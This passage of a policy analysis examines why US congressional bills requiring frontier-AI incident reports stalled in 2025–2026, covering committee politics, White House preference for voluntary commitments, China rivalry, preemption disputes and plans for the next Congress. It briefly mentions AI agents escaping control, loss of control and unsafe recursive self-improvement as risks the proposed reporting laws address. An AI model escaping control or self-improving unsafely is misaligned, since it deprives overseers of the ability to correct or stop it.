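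The failure of a unanimous consent request is very little evidence about a bill's support, because one senator can block a bill that the other 99 would accept. Warner's bill did not yet have a number. But Cruz had to explain his objection in public, so the episode is some of the best evidence of what the Republican negotiators wanted.

### Time and committee jurisdiction

The failure of S. 5616 is the easiest to explain. Its sponsors spent eight months turning their framework into a bill, and Romney, who was retiring from the Senate, introduced it 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. Congress can pass a bill that fast only if the leaders of both parties have already agreed on it, and there is no sign that they had.

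S. 2938 had plenty of time. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it more than 14 months ago, with over 15 months of the Congress remaining. The House bills of 2026 had less time. A bill filed on 23 July had over five months left, but the House spent much of that time away. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Saxena reported. The House stayed in recess until early November, so the shortage of time was partly a choice by the people who set the calendar.

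Divided committee jurisdiction is a documented cause of delay for the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan had to split the bill to suit the committees, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The Science Committee finished its part of the bill in July, just as the FRONTIER Act was starting out elsewhere.

Divided jurisdiction probably delayed the House bills by some months, and it made waiting easier for an unenthusiastic chair. But S. 2938 went to a single committee and moved no faster, and committees can share a subject when their leaders want a result.

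Disputes over committee jurisdiction could cause more trouble next year. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues describe. A special panel might not have the power to send bills to the floor, but it could hold hearings on all parts of a reporting law.

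### What the committee chairs put first

Committee chairs do not have to explain why they leave a bill off the schedule, so the main evidence is which bills the committee took up. In July 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, approved 17 bills on energy, illegal drugs and health-care prices, listed in its *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills*. One, on the energy costs that AI data centres impose on families, passed by 44 votes to none, but none of the 17 dealt with frontier models. The FRONTIER Act was at most a few days old that month, so its absence means little. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act had been with the committee since June, but it had no cosponsors to press for it.

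Cruz's committee also found time that summer to approve bills on chatbots, AI toys and the privacy of young people who use AI, all by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz was the lead sponsor of the chatbot bill, which would require parental consent before a teenager could open an account. He is evidently willing to impose duties on AI companies when the harm is to children.

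The same meeting took up the Kids Online Safety Act, which had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in the previous Congress but had not become law. It was now back in committee with 75 cosponsors. Since a bill with that much support can pass one chamber and still fail, the failure of the reporting bills doesn't require an elaborate explanation.

Cruz was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier AI with Thune and Klobuchar, the two sponsors of S. 3312. Thune had become majority leader in January 2025, which gave him control of the Senate's schedule. By late September the talks had reached a standstill, and both Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.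 Cruz said he was "frustrated by that" and attributed the lack of a Senate bill to the negotiators' failure to agree.

### A White House that prefers voluntary commitments

No reporting bill reached President Trump, but he influenced the people who decide what gets a vote. In mid-September he said that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new rules, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan. He also dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

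The administration offered alternatives to legislation. Its June executive order invited developers to show the government their models before release. On 29 September, Trump had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies, and the White House then published a commitment they had all signed. It made every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps such as internal controls and outside review. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*, Trump described this as "self-regulation", backed by the Justice Department and the FBI. When reporters asked him why the executives deserved such trust, he said they were "outstanding people".

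After attending the lunch, Johnson praised the companies' principles and promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation. The voluntary commitments probably made delay easier to defend, since a party leader could point to them when asked what Washington was doing. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, responded the same day by asking whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would put safety above the value of their shares.

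The White House objected to new federal duties but was open to some legislation. In March it had asked Congress for a statute that would limit state regulation of AI, and according to the September commitment, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Some Republicans disagreed with the administration. Hawley wanted compulsory testing, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, but neither senator controlled which measures reached a floor vote.

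Trump's resistance is better documented than most of the other explanations, and it would have given Johnson and Thune a good reason not to spend scarce floor time on a bill he might refuse to sign. However, there is no public record of him telling either of them to hold back a particular bill.

### Did industry lobbying stop the bills?

Some companies and trade groups opposed parts of the bills. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. In March, the blog Chemical Facility Security News suggested that industry opposition might stop S. 2938, but this was the writer's guess, and it described no lobbying.

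Hendrix noted that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, by contrast, supported the June draft, including its audits. They may have cared more about the draft's freeze on state laws than about the audits. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By then, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, were both asking for more government oversight.

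The companies closest to the president may have mattered more in blocking the bills than the industry as a whole. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of AI escaping control, and Huang was one of Trump's advisers on AI, according to AFP's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*. Nvidia sells the chips that training runs use, so it has an interest in fast, unrestricted development. But Trump had long favoured light regulation, and it is hard to separate the effect of Huang's advice from what the president already believed.

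OpenAI's position is also limited evidence of its intentions, because a company can call for national rules while opposing the details of every bill that would create them. Its endorsement of a specific bill with a compute threshold, deadlines and fines would be better evidence.

### Fear of losing to China

The day before the White House lunch, Johnson told Fox Business that "we'll lose the race to China" if Congress rushed in and over-regulated. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China when he blocked Warner's bill. Liccardo, who supports safety rules, said competition with China was the argument he heard against them.

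The fear of slowing American companies was clearly sincere enough to be a regular talking point, but it applies to some proposals much more than others. A moratorium on training would plainly slow them, and a compulsory 45-day wait before release might too. Having to report accidents would hardly slow anyone. Thune himself told reporters in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

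Fear of China can also lead to regulation. In November, Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, even though such limits reduce American chipmakers' sales. Members who worry about China will evidently accept burdens on the industry that seem to hurt China more. Fear of China has so far mostly worked against supporters of a reporting duty, but they could make a similar case, because reports of stolen weights would help officials catch foreign spies.

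### State laws and the power to block a release

Preemption has divided negotiators in both chambers. Cruz insisted that any federal standard for advanced AI must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. In the House, Republican Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", and Lieu and his fellow commission leaders rejected the June draft. A bill that strictly limits state rules loses the support of many Democrats and some conservatives, but Cruz and probably the president won't support a bill without those limits.

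This does not fully explain the Senate's failure, because Cruz also thought Warner's bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". The Senate negotiators had been discussing whether the government should have to involve a federal court to block a model it considered unsafe. The court provisions in their plan would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

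A duty to tell an agency about a stolen model gives no one the power to block a release, and it can exist alongside similar state duties with little extra paperwork. But the negotiators tied reporting to two separate and much harder questions, state power and the courts. They may have had no choice, since Republicans would probably have wanted something in return for any new federal duty. The link meant that a disagreement over either question could hold up incident reports that almost nobody opposed in principle.

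### A law that did pass

Some people's explanation, that Congress is too divided to pass anything, became harder to believe on 3 December 2026, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 20 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk*. Trump signed it less than four weeks after the Senate's first vote to advance it, on 9 November.

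Republicans supplied 202 votes in the House, 11 short of a majority of those voting, so the act passed only because 46 Democrats and an independent also voted for it. It also imposes a duty on the AI industry by requiring new data centres to pay for the extra electricity generation and transmission they need (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). A divided Congress could therefore regulate AI companies during a lame-duck session, and Trump would sign the result.

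The permitting bill had advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Trump wanted it, and had called it a "BIG WIN" weeks before the House voted. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) describes it as a rare case in which Trump worked with Democrats instead of relying on executive orders or Republican votes.

The permitting bill had also been negotiated for years. Guthrie counted 18 hearings and 81 expert witnesses on permitting in his committee during this Congress (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to the FRONTIER Act, which was only four months old, but it suggests how much preparation a chair may want before taking a large bill to the floor, and how far behind the AI bills were.

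The third advantage is more a matter of interpretation. The permitting law gave industry faster approvals along with the new duty on data centres, so companies had a reason to want it. A reporting bill can mainly offer them relief from state laws. If that is right, Trahan's plan to let stricter state laws survive will make the FRONTIER Act more acceptable to Democrats but remove much of its appeal to everyone else.

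One bill's success cannot prove why another failed, but it does show that neither the lame-duck calendar nor party conflict alone made an AI law impossible. The AI bills lacked an agreed text and a president who wanted a law, and both facts are on record. The influence of lobbyists and of the chairs' private preferences is still a matter of inference.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally replace Cruz as chair.

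One exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved over 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. But the poll combined the two subjects, so it grouped voters angry about electricity bills with voters worried about escaped AI agents, and only the second group has much reason to care about training reports.

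Trump will be president for the whole of the next Congress. If he vetoed a reporting bill, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting. Even if all the Democrats voted together, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Democrats can now get a bill out of committee and probably through the House, but they still have to negotiate with Trump, who prefers voluntary commitments.

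Congressional committees can get information without a new law by subpoenaing documents and witnesses, and Democrats have signalled that they intend to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Subpoenas are useful for investigating past events at a particular company, but they are a poor way to learn about upcoming training runs, because a committee has to know what to ask for and the company's duty ends once it has answered.

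### What could pass before January

The AI legislation most likely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 is a set of chip export limits that members want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes each year. One version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. These limits would not require American developers to report what they train.

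The FRONTIER Act seems unlikely to pass, because Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's revision by the end of November. Even if the House passed the original version, the Senate would have only days to consider it. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Any senator could try the same sort of shortcut that Warner tried in September, but Cruz could object again.

Democrats also have less reason to hurry than they did before the election. Those who voted against the permitting bill argued that the party should wait until it controlled both chambers and could get better terms. A Democrat who dislikes the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act could decide to wait for the same reason. While they waited, no federal law would require a report of the next serious accident.

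### Plans for the next Congress

Several members and members-elect have announced what they want to do in the 120th Congress, and reporting appears in many of the plans:

- Cantwell published a framework in October, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to report promptly when they lost control of an agent, found dangerous cyber capabilities, had a critical safeguard fail or discovered unsafe recursive self-improvement.
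- Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has won a House seat, wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers.
- Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency and compulsory reports of breaches, together with a ban on superintelligence.
- Warner proposes a process led by NIST to test and verify models.
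- Lieu plans to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act.
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of federal safeguards is in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems could face criminal penalties.

Cantwell's plan probably matters most for reporting, because she is likely to control the committee that has held S. 2938 since 2025. Her list of reportable events resembles Moran's in the AI Incident Reporting Act, so she may be able to make a deal with at least one House Republican. Trump seems much less likely to sign Khanna's and El-Sayed's bans. The bans could help a reporting bill by making it look moderate, or hurt it if their supporters refused to accept anything weaker.

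Moran also leads a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. The caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to help write AI bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, it also intends to find out what happened by calling its own contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.
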